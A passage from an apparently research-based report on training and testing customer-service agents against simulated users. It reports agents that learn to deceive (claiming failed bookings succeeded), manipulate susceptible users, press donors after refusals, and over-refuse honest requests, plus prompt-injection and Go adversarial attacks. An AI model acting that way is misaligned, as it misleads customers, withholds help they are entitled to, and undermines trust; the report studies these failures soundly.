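In Self-RedTeam, an attacker facing a fixed defender used a single tactic in most of its prompts. If developers train an agent for a long time against such an attacker before updating the attacker, the agent mostly learns one defence. Updating the attacker more often helps, but the two sides can then cycle between strategies, as the lenient and strict airline agents did.

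Suppose the agent now has three possible habits and the simulator can play three customers. The table gives invented failure rates.

| Agent's habit | Gives her reason late | Is impatient | Has an outdated profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the first "yes" | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Asks about every condition | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| Fills gaps from the profile | 30% | 0% | 60% |

An agent that acts early misses a reason the customer gives late, one that asks about everything drives impatient customers away, and one that relies on the customer's profile charges an expired card. Suppose the user simulator and the agent each always switch to the best response to what the other is doing now.

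| Round | Simulator's best response | Failures | Agent's best response | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (agent acts on the first "yes") | Gives her reason late | 60% | Asks about every condition | 0% |
| 2 | Is impatient | 60% | Fills gaps from the profile | 0% |
| 3 | Has an outdated profile | 60% | Acts on the first "yes" | 0% |
| 4 | Gives her reason late | 60% | Asks about every condition | 0% |

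The agent is no better after round 3 than it was at the start, even though the failure rate falls from 60% to 0% in every round. This is because each habit fails in 30% of conversations on average across the three customers.

Training the agent against an equal mix of all the customers met so far helps because it favours a habit that works fairly well with everyone over one that suits a particular customer. Suppose the agent could learn a fourth habit, asking only for what the records can't supply, which fails 10% of the time with every customer. An agent that trains against only the latest customer will never adopt this habit, because one of the original three never fails with that customer. But against an equal mix of the first two customers, the best of the original three fails 15% of the time, so the agent adopts the fourth. The simulator then has no customer that makes the agent fail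 more than 10% of the time.

An agent can also forget a defence, even when keeping it would not hurt performance, because training on new conversations changes the same network weights. This differs from a cycle, in which the agent drops a defence because something else works better against the current customer. Including some old customers in every round of training protects against both problems.

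Policy Space Response Oracles is a more systematic method. Developers keep a collection of agents and simulators, play them against each other and use the results to choose a mixture of opponents. They then train a new agent and a new simulator against that mixture, add both to the collection and repeat. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, note that training each new player separately becomes "prohibitively expensive" when simulation takes a lot of computation, as it does when a language model writes every message.

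A pool also contains only customers already found in training, and its members can adapt to each other. Suh and colleagues warn that agents trained in a population may settle on private conventions that fail with people. This would be less likely if the pool always included a frozen simulator based on human data.

### Weaknesses in superhuman Go programs

Even in Go, one of the great successes of self-play, a trained agent can be brittle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The researchers froze KataGo and trained an adversary against it, letting the adversary use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

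The adversary won by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones and then gradually surrounding and capturing the ring, not by playing Go well. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until it was too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo had probably met too few such positions in self-play to learn to judge them, since neither side had a reason to aim for them.

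In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested three defences. One added hand-made positions featuring the ring attack to the training, another alternated between training an adversary and training the program against it, and the third used a different network design. Some of the defended programs resisted the old attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, mostly with variants of the ring attack. The alternating defence, which is the closest of the three to adversarial self-play between a user simulator and an agent, taught the program to resist particular versions of the attack but did not fix the general weakness.

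An agent with a high success rate against every opponent it met in training may still have a simple weakness that a new opponent could find. If this is true of Go, it is likely to be true of customer service, where there are far more possible conversations than Go games and the agents are much less reliable.

The comparison with Go is weaker in other ways. Any legal win counts in Go, but validity checks rule out many of a simulated customer's attacks. Language models also start with a great deal of human text, so they may cope better with situations they did not practise. An airline has defences that a Go program lacks, such as software that blocks forbidden tool calls. The ring attack worked on several Go programs, but StressSim's instructions transferred poorly between agents, so other service agents may not share one agent's weakness.

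### Tests that would reveal brittleness

Developers can keep some simulators out of training and use them only for tests. At least one should have learned from real customers, and the others should use different underlying models, because simulators made by prompting the same model in different ways may share its habits. Developers should also test the untrained agent with these simulators, and preferably an agent trained with a different simulator, so they can tell whether the trained agent fails because it is brittle or because the tests are hard.

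They also need several training runs. Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a small simulator and another with a large one. After four passes through the tasks, each agent did better with its own simulator, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes this pattern had disappeared. The differences were within the noise, and a developer who stopped after four passes could easily have mistaken them for brittleness.

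Developers can detect cycling and forgetting by saving the simulator and the agent after every round and testing each agent against all earlier simulators. In the three-customer example, the agent from round 3 fails 0% of the time with the latest customer but 60% of the time with the one from round 1. If failures with an old simulator return, developers can train the agent on a mixture of old and new simulators. If the agent then handles both, it had forgotten the defence or had no reason to keep it. If it still fails, the two simulators may require behaviour that the agent has not yet learned to combine.

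To find new attacks, developers have to start a fresh search against the trained agent, as the Go researchers did. The new simulator should not begin as a copy of the training opponent, because a copy might repeat attacks the agent already resists. For comparison, developers should run the same search against the agent from before training, with the same number of conversations and the same validity checks. If the search finds failures just as quickly in both agents, the training protected the agent only from its old opponent.

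A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent handles 300 random conversations without a failure, its failure rate with that simulator is probably below 1%, but a different kind of customer could still make it fail every time. Developers can vary the starting instructions and the model behind the simulator, and report how many conversations each search used. They should also test behaviour that the reward ignored, which doesn't always require a search. Bao and colleagues removed the customer's "yes" and found that the agent was careless about consent.

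## How the trained agent can become manipulative or over-defensive

Training against a resisting user can make an agent brittle, and it can also teach the agent bad conduct that raises its score. The agent may learn to manipulate the user instead of helping her, for example by falsely telling a customer that her refund has gone through so that she leaves satisfied. Or it may learn to treat every customer as an opponent, and refuse a sick traveller's request because she also mentions a meeting.

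### Early requests and repeated pressure in MASP

At test time, MASP's charity agent relied on two routines. The warm-up routine has it introduce the subject and find out what the user thinks, and the closing routine prompts it to ask for the donation. Liu and colleagues switched these off separately and together. The table shows the results from 99 conversations with the hard user. A success counts as rational if a judge model found the user's replies consistently rational until she agreed.

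| Routines in use | Success | Rational success |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 78.8% | 56.6% |
| Closing only | 72.7% | 28.3% |
| Warm-up only | 70.7% | 49.5% |
| Neither | 62.6% | 39.4% |

Without the warm-up, the agent got 72 donations instead of 78, but its rational successes halved, from 56 to 28. It also got donations sooner. The reported average length hardly changed with the hard user, but that average counts every failure as eight exchanges. Successes alone took about 3.3 exchanges instead of 3.6. Liu and colleagues describe this as a shortcut, in which the agent asks for a commitment before the user has any good reason to give one.

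A developer who saw only the success rate would have missed most of this change. The change is weaker evidence that self-play taught the agent to press people, because all four rows use the same trained model. Rational success was higher with neither routine than with the closing routine alone, so the hand-written prompt to ask for money probably caused much of the pressure.

The routines did not always stop the agent from pressing users who had refused. With both in use, the agent failed 21 times, and in 20 of these conversations the user refused at least three times. The researchers found repeated pressure in 10 failures, financial constraints in 8 and unanswered questions about trust or information in 5, with some conversations in more than one group. In some failures, the agent kept asking after the user had clearly said she could not afford to give. The agent's reward includes nothing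 for accepting a reasonable refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent should respond to low receptivity with better information or end the conversation politely.

### Learning to deceive from simulated feedback

The 2017 negotiation agent learned to feign interest in items it did not want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found more harmful behaviour in a small language model, Llama-3-8B. Simulated users gave its messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the model more likely to write the kind they approved.

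In one test, a user wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the tool's output and tended to give bad feedback when the agent mentioned the error. The agent learned to say the booking had succeeded, to continue without mentioning the error, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

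The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the agent from lying about the booking, but the agent more often steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training data did not help much either, even when it made up 75% of the data.

In another test, users talked to a therapy chatbot about habits such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the habit, and these users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage them and give the other users proper advice. It also learned to target the susceptible users when their profiles did not mention gullibility. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original. Reading a random sample of 50 conversations would not be a reliable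 check, since there is a 36% chance that none of them would involve a susceptible user.

The researchers built these users to reward bad conduct, so the experiments do not show how often it would arise with ordinary customers. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. In exploratory runs of up to ten exchanges, training was unstable and harm was not significantly greater than in the short conversations.

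*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used simulated audiences with less contrived preferences. Two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and 20 simulated people with different personas chose the one they preferred from each pair. The researchers trained each model on the winning texts and, in one version, also on the audience's stated reasons. They then used GPT-4o to look for five kinds of harmful content.

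Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harmful content. The exception was false information in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% or 6.6%, depending on the training method. The largest relative increase was in false information in Qwen's posts, from 1.7% to 4.8%. In sales, which is closest to customer service, the share of misleading pitches rose from 0.9% to at most 1.4% for Qwen and from 2.3% to at most 2.6% for Llama. El and Zou stress the relative increases, but the 57% increase for Qwen's sales pitches is about 5 extra misleading pitches in 1,000. In the same training run, Qwen's win rate in sales rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

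The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 paired comparisons (56.2%). A seller would therefore have a commercial reason to train this way and might not notice a small rise in false claims.

### Simulators that give in too easily

An agent can learn to manipulate a simulated user only if manipulation works. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that most simulators give in too easily. They tested this with 220 situations in which the agent uses one of 11 kinds of trap, such as false urgency or the sunk-cost fallacy, where the agent argues that the user has already invested too much to stop. GPT-4o scored how well each simulator protected the user's interests.

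| Simulator | Strategy score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| CharacterGLM, a role-playing model | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-32B with written reasoning | 52.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 |
| UserLM-R1, built on Qwen3-32B | 74.5 |

Before each reply, UserLM-R1 infers the agent's goal, reviews the simulated user's concerns, and updates the user's levels of trust, patience, emotion and participation. One of its training rewards is for recognising and countering traps. The test measures much the same skill, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences. Human evaluators clearly preferred its replies to DeepSeek-R1's in the trap situations, but in ordinary conversations it won 44 comparisons and lost 48.

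Zhang and colleagues also trained sales and recruitment agents with each of these two simulators. The agents trained with UserLM-R1 performed better, especially with assertive buyers on a budget and demanding job candidates. The researchers report how well the agents performed but not how honest they were, so the agents may have learned to make better offers or to manipulate more skilfully. Training with a simulator that has learned to counterattack could also make agents expect hostility from ordinary customers.

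### Information the agent has to earn

Ordinary simulated users tend to volunteer too much, so some developers make what the user reveals depend on how the agent behaves. In *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test for finance agents, the user discusses only what the agent asks about or proposes, and objects if a proposal conflicts with what she wants. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reveals a hidden detail only when a question precisely matches it. An airline customer built this way would mention the moved meeting only if the agent asked why she was cancelling, so asking a useful question would help the agent.

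*CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that offer emotional support, introduced a stricter version that responds to how the agent treats the user. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, set out its rules. The user passes through five levels of trust, called gates:

1. The conversation opens.
2. The agent asks a relevant open question, or the topic continues naturally.
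3. The agent accurately describes what she feels, without judging her or rushing into advice.
4. It keeps this up for at least two exchanges.
5. She reveals a feeling, and the agent neither avoids the subject nor lectures her.

The gates determine whether the simulated user may share only basic facts, her feelings as well, or her deepest worries, though she may still choose to say nothing. If the agent lectures her at the fourth gate, she falls back to the third and becomes guarded about the subject. A bland reply there drops her to the second but doesn't make her guarded. An agent trained on gate levels alone would therefore lose less by lecturing than by replying blandly, which is probably not what a developer wants.

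Removing the descriptions of each user's gates from the simulator's training data changed its ranking of 12 companion systems more than rerunning with a new random seed did. Prompting GPT-5.1 to play the user instead barely changed the ranking but raised every system's score. This might not matter to a developer comparing systems, but one checking whether a system was good enough would get too favourable an answer.

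These tests used agents that had already been trained. During training, the gate would make blunt pressure less rewarding, but an agent could learn to repeat whatever phrases open it. An agent that learns to show sympathy in order to extract information is also being manipulative.

### When refusing everything wins

Suppose an airline agent trains on 1,000 cancellation requests, 800 from ineligible customers and 200 from eligible ones. At one point in training, the agent wrongly cancels 25% of the ineligible customers' bookings and helps 90% of the eligible customers. The table compares this agent with one that refuses everyone.

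| Reward | Current agent | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| −1 for each wrongful cancellation | −200 | 0 |
| +1 for each correct decision | 780 | 800 |
| +1 for each correct decision, with 500 customers of each kind | 825 | 500 |

The first reward ignores entitled customers altogether, so refusing is perfect. The second counts them, but refusing still wins because there are so few. Let h be the share of ineligible customers, v the rate of wrongful cancellations and s the share of entitled customers helped. With one point per correct decision, the agent beats blanket refusal only if

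(1 − h)s > hv.

With h = 0.8 and s = 0.9, v has to be below 22.5%. An agent that starts above this level can raise its reward by refusing more often, and may never learn to tell the two kinds of customer apart.

If the simulator is rewarded only when the agent violates policy, it has no incentive to play customers who are entitled to what they request, and they may appear less and less often in training. If it is also rewarded when the agent turns away such a customer, it will exploit an agent that refuses everyone.

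Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train an attacker to rewrite harmful and harmless requests without changing their meaning. They reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, and they reward the defender for the opposite. They do not make the attacker's reward the negative of the defender's, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is a bad answer to any request.

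### Over-refusal after adversarial training

The clearest measurements come from Self-RedTeam, where Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmless but suspicious-looking prompts after every version of the training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes over-refusal to harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as requests to play a role. One 8-billion-parameter model refused these requests 17.5% of the time. To reduce such refusals, the researchers sample four answers to each request and add one that is not a refusal to the training data.

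In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe self-play on a much larger scale at OpenAI. Their attacker mostly plants malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The defender earns its reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task, so it cannot succeed by abandoning the work. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in a repeat of an earlier red-teaming competition, fewer than 4% of attempts against it succeeded. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal but give no figure, so it is unclear how often the more resistant model refuses honest users.

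An attacker can teach a defender to mistrust an honest request. In one example, the defender's instructions banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted Chinese characters as a violation. A defender trained on many such cases could learn to refuse people who write in Chinese, even though nobody intended that rule.

None of these experiments measured how often a customer-service agent transfers honest customers to a human after adversarial training. Such training could plausibly cause needless transfers, since Shim and colleagues found that agents often transferred difficult customers even without it.

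### Matched legitimate requests

To detect over-refusal, developers can pair each forbidden request with a similar one that the rules allow. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a retail agent with 33 tools. In one attack, a customer wants a purchase refunded to a new gift card and sent to an outside email address, without the required approval. In the matched task, she wants the refund put on a gift card already on her account. An agent that learns to refuse all gift-card refunds will fail the matched task.

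In some attacks, the simulated customer runs out of tactics, accepts the refusal, and then asks for something the rules allow. The agent fails if it refuses that request too. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) applies a similar principle when generating tasks. A customer might make a permitted exchange and then ask for a second one on the same order, and the agent must refuse the second without abandoning the first or transferring her.

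Hashemi Rad and colleagues combine the two abilities in a measure called Paired Selective Trustworthiness. For each scenario, the agent earns credit for safely refusing the attack in proportion to its success on the matched legitimate tasks. If the airline requests above formed one scenario, the current agent would score 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68, and the agent that refuses everyone would score 1 × 0, or 0. This score no longer depends on how many customers of each kind the test includes.

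In tests, two defences that work while the agent is running, without retraining it, reduced the failure rate under attack by 8% to 9% on average. However, they did not consistently improve the combined measure, and sometimes made the agent worse at separating permitted requests from forbidden ones. The failure rate counts both forbidden actions and failures to complete a legitimate alternative, so developers should also report the two separately.

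The opposite mistake, trusting a customer too easily, is also common. When the customer first completed an unrelated, honest task in the same conversation, the failure rate rose by a further 17%. An agent therefore should not judge a request by how pleasant or difficult the customer has been.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam trains one model as both attacker and defender, so the attacker's habits may carry over into its work as an agent. Paulus and colleagues use separate models because they argue that shared weights mix conflicting aims, and that a model which writes harmful attacks when prompted is necessarily unsafe as a defender. But their system also differs from Self-RedTeam in its judge, rewards and learning algorithm, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of sharing weights.

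The direct evidence is of refusals carrying over from the defender role to the attacker role. In one Self-RedTeam run with Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and colleagues found that the attacker began refusing to write attacks after about 200 training steps. It even declined to rewrite a harmless prompt because the result would be historically inaccurate. As a defender, the same model refused slightly more harmless requests than a version whose attacker kept working. The Llama attacker refused in 25.3% of sampled attacks, compared with 7.2% when training started from a version of Llama with its refusals largely removed. The researchers attribute the problem to Llama's original safety training, so self-play may not have created it.

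Nobody seems to have tested whether practice at deceiving an agent makes a model more deceptive towards customers. Williams and colleagues offer indirect evidence that it might, because harmful habits learned in one setting often appeared in others. Wallace and colleagues kept the attacker separate from the production model and mixed ordinary training, including honesty training, into the attacker's training. Keeping the models separate does not remove every risk, because criminals could also use a trained attacker. GPT-Red, one such attacker, got a live shop agent at OpenAI's office to cut prices sharply and cancel another customer's order.

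### Whether the reward is to blame

Williams and colleagues attribute manipulation to imperfect feedback and expect it with any training method that optimises that feedback. By the same reasoning, over-refusal comes from a reward that gives too little weight to honest customers rather than from self-play.

An agent can learn to deceive without an opponent that adapts. Williams and colleagues and El and Zou used simulators that never learned, and the 2017 negotiation agent trained against a frozen partner. Training against Self-RedTeam's adaptive attacker also caused only slightly more needless refusals than training against a fixed set of prompts.

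But a better reward may not be enough. Self-RedTeam penalised needless refusals throughout training, yet Llama still refused nearly half of the harmless prompts that looked suspicious when it trained without private reasoning. Filtering out the lies about bookings led to subtler steering, because the filter missed some kinds of manipulation. An adversarial simulator also makes errors in the reward more harmful by searching for them, as the request for Chinese shows. That error might have affected a few cases in a fixed set of conversations, but an attacker rewarded for exploiting it will produce many more.

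Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two agents with the same reward, one against a frozen simulator and one against a simulator that learns, and then testing both with the same honest customers. SEAD made a similar comparison but measured completed calls and the simulated owner's realism. Counting each agent's false statements, repeated requests after a refusal and needless transfers would show whether training against the learning simulator makes the agent behave worse.

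## Whether failures found in simulation happen with real people

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in conversations with simulated users. When a search makes the airline agent cancel a ticket it should have kept, the developers learn that the agent can make this mistake, but not how often it will do so with customers or whether an agent that does better in the search will also do better with them.

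One recorded conversation is enough to show that a failure can happen, if a customer could plausibly have written the same messages. The two people who checked StressSim's conversations were judging whether a customer could plausibly behave that way. They had no evidence that any customer ever had.

### Why a worst-case search cannot give a frequency

Suppose the search settles on a customer who mentions her moved meeting only when she confirms, and the agent wrongly cancels her ticket in 12 of 20 conversations. How often this happens in practice depends on two numbers:

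failure rate = share of conversations with this behaviour × failure rate when it occurs

The search estimates only how often the agent fails when a user behaves this way, which is 60% of the time. At that rate, the agent will make this mistake once in 10,000 real conversations if the behaviour occurs in one in 6,000, and 300 times if it occurs in one in 20. The 12 failures fit both cases equally well. A longer search would not show which is right, because it selects behaviour that makes the agent fail, regardless of how common that behaviour is.

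*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the general problem as estimating Pr[C(M(x)) = 1] for inputs x drawn from a distribution D, where M is the model and C is 1 if its output has the property in question. The probability depends on D. For an airline, D is the distribution of conversations its customers actually have, but an adversarial search concentrates on inputs that cause failures. In the four-hour tests of *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants*, the same six models failed in 19.2% of conversations with an ordinary simulator and 82.7% with adversarial strategies, but neither figure estimates how often they would fail with real drivers.

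Adversarial instructions may also make little difference. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, use simulated users to test whether chatbots help or harm people, for example by encouraging dependence. The simulator has a hidden goal of provoking the bad behaviour and changes tactics when the chatbot deflects it. Across 48 scenarios and three chatbots, 39.8% of conversations had a detected failure with this guidance, compared with 35.9% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.7 to 12.0 percentage points, so the guidance may have had no effect or may have raised the number of failures by a third. The researchers call the result inconclusive. Their simulator follows fixed instructions and does not learn from earlier failures, so the result is weak evidence about an optimised search like StressSim's.

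### What it would take to estimate the rate

The direct way to learn whether a simulated failure happens with real people is to check a random sample of real conversations. If a mistake occurs once in 10,000 conversations, developers would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The verifier would also have to be extremely accurate, because if it wrongly flagged 1% of correct conversations, developers would have to read about 300 false alarms to find perhaps three real failures.

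Estimating how often a situation arises separately from how often the agent fails in it usually takes less work. Suppose the airline searches 50,000 logged conversations for customers who gave a disqualifying reason only as they confirmed, and finds eight. It then recreates the situation 100 times with the current agent, which fails 60 times. The estimated rate is 8/50,000 × 0.6, or about one in 10,000. Because eight is a small count, the true rate could easily be anywhere from one in 24,000 to one in 5,000. The estimate also covers only this behaviour, and other customers may trigger the same mistake in ways the adversarial search did not cover.

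Researchers have developed statistical methods for rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion by breaking a rare event into stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the queries in a small test that come closest to producing the behaviour. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This method needs test queries that resemble those people will send, so developers cannot apply it to conversations that a search selected for causing failures.

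### People in the simulator's place

All these estimates depend on knowing how customers behave. In the largest comparison for service agents, Zhou and colleagues ran tau-bench with people playing the customer. They recruited 451 US adults through Prolific, a site for paid research studies, and three different people attempted each of the 165 tasks. Participants read the simulated customer's instructions and chatted with the same GPT-5.2 agent that the researchers used to test 31 simulators.

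The people wrote much less and were much less polite. The table compares them with GPT-4o playing the customer.

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one retail task, GPT-4o and a real person each played a customer returning an air purifier. GPT-4o gave the name and postcode in a full sentence, volunteered that it did not have the order number, and finished in three turns. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", had to identify himself again after an error, and took eight turns. In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong reservation. The person answered "Wrong reservation" and repeated it, while GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a trip that did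 not match its instructions.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained specially to imitate users than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. Developers could easily tune an adversarial simulator until the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time, and the simulator might still produce failures that people never cause.

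Calibration error is a stricter comparison. It is calculated by grouping tasks by difficulty and averaging the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human users. The error was 8.1 percentage points between separate groups of people, 9.6 with GPT-4o as the simulated user, and 17.2 with GPT-5.1. *MIMESIS* reports an error of 6.9 points for its trained simulator, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5.

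Telling a simulator to be difficult can make it less like real customers. Zhou and colleagues also instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, and its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty in 13% of its messages, compared with 6% for people on the same tasks.

Participants' ratings also differed from tau-bench's scores. They rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench scored as failures, and rated as unsuccessful or only partly successful 33% of those it scored as successes. Participants could not see the final database, so some probably missed real mistakes. Even so, a simulator rewarded for tau-bench failures would collect many conversations that satisfied the customer and miss others that did not.

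Participants in the study were role-playing customers, not trying to get their own money back, so they may have behaved differently from real customers. The study also used a model to screen out careless participants, which may have removed some of the mistakes that real customers make.

### Whom the simulators represent

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, looked at a wider range of people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer in tau-bench's 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. That difference of nearly 9 points is large enough to make one agent look better than another when only the simulator has changed.

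They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four of 18 retail tasks. The researchers chose these tasks so that the agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100%. The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table gives the results for people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country.

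| Participants | Calibration error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, AAVE | 18.9 | 41.0% |

Simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and Indian participants. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers, a statistically significant difference. The gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 of the AAVE speakers were that old. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

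Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants, not far from the 50% that the choice of tasks implies for the simulator. But it succeeded with people in 30.8% of conversations on tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and in only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time. Part of the result for the hardest tasks is probably a selection effect, because the researchers picked tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those would have succeeded in a sixth.

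The failures also had different causes. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Responsible for the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Most failures with people came from ambiguity, misunderstanding or following only part of the instructions. Role-playing explains some of these failures, since a real customer is less likely to misunderstand her own order. But adversarial search can miss such failures. StressSim discards any conversation in which the customer leaves out a required fact, so that the agent always has a fair chance. A search with that rule cannot find failures that begin with an incomplete request, even though a good agent could often prevent them by asking another question.

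### Whether simulators reproduce the same failures

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) comes closest to testing whether the same failure happens with both people and simulators, although its simulator is not adversarial. The study uses 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study. A system called CUE turns each conversation into a description of how the person behaved, and a simulator then attempts the same task using that description. If the simulator is accurate, the agent should succeed and fail in the same cases as it did with people.

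The simulated conversations mostly did not reproduce the outcomes of the human ones. The researchers measured agreement between outcomes with macro-F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0.5 for guessing at the right overall success rate. CUE scored 0.57 with GPT-5.4 Mini as the simulator and 0.62 with Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. When the agent was to blame for both the human and the simulated failure, the researchers also checked whether it had made the same kind of mistake. CUE's scores on this were low, at 0.24 and 0.22, though better than the 0.16 and 0.14 of the same models without a description. Repeating a conversation with the same person might not give a perfect score either, because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

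CUE did better at matching the overall mix of failures. With GPT-5.4 Mini and newly generated users, about 18% of the agent's failures would have had to change category to match the mix seen with people, compared with 24% for the model alone. Developers could therefore use such a simulator to estimate which kinds of mistake are common, but probably not to predict the outcome of a particular conversation.

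Sounding human did not guarantee realistic failures. With Gemini, the personas from *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* scored 0.89 on a measure of natural behaviour, while CUE scored 0.57. But the outcomes from those personas matched human outcomes less well than the outcomes from Gemini with no persona (0.42 compared with 0.56). The naturalness measure favours the personas because their developers optimised them for the same features, which is another reason not to rely on it.

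### Whether agents keep their ranking

A simulator that gets every failure rate wrong could still rank two agents correctly, which is all a developer needs to choose between them. A worst-case search may rank them wrongly. Suppose agent A fails 60% of the time with a type of customer who appears once in 6,000 conversations and 5% of the time with everyone else, while agent B fails 20% of the time with that type and 10% of the time with everyone else. The search ranks B first because its highest failure rate is lower, although customers would have about half as many failures with A.

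StressSim's transfer tests show that the ranking of two agents can depend on which one the search targeted. On retail tasks, gemini-3.8-flash and gpt-5.6-sol had similar pass^4 scores with the standard customer, and again when Sharma and colleagues searched against each agent separately. But when both were tested with the instructions found against gemini-3.8-flash, gpt-5.6-sol looked three times as reliable. Developers who want to compare worst cases therefore have to search against each agent separately, and they would still not know which agent real customers would find more reliable.

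No one seems to have compared an adversarial simulator's ranking of agents with a ranking based on real people's sessions. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team from the tau-bench study, provides the best evidence on ordinary simulators. It used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps, games and designs. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents, and the researchers compared each simulator's ranking of the agents with one based on about 1,000 other real sessions per agent.

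The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of agents in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The highest tau for any simulator was 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs among the nine agents in the right order. The simulator with the best overall score, which also counts resemblance to real users, had a tau of only 0.44, or about 26 pairs in the right order. MIMESIS, which matched people's success rates well on tau-bench, had the lowest tau, so accuracy in one domain may not carry over to another. The same judge model labelled satisfaction in both the real and the simulated sessions, which may have made the agreement look better than it was.

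A simulator can hide a difference between agents. In one replay, the user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only prompts for making the images elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also planted ten faults in a simulator, such as pursuing the wrong goal, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing measures of simulator quality scored it lower. The measures from three earlier studies each detected five or six of the faults, and the behavioural measures from the tau-bench study detected none. All four sets missed the favouritism. The team's own set detected all ten faults, but they designed it with these faults in mind. Stopping conversations too early also made the simulator look more realistic on some of the team's measures, because it normally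 wrote more messages than people do.

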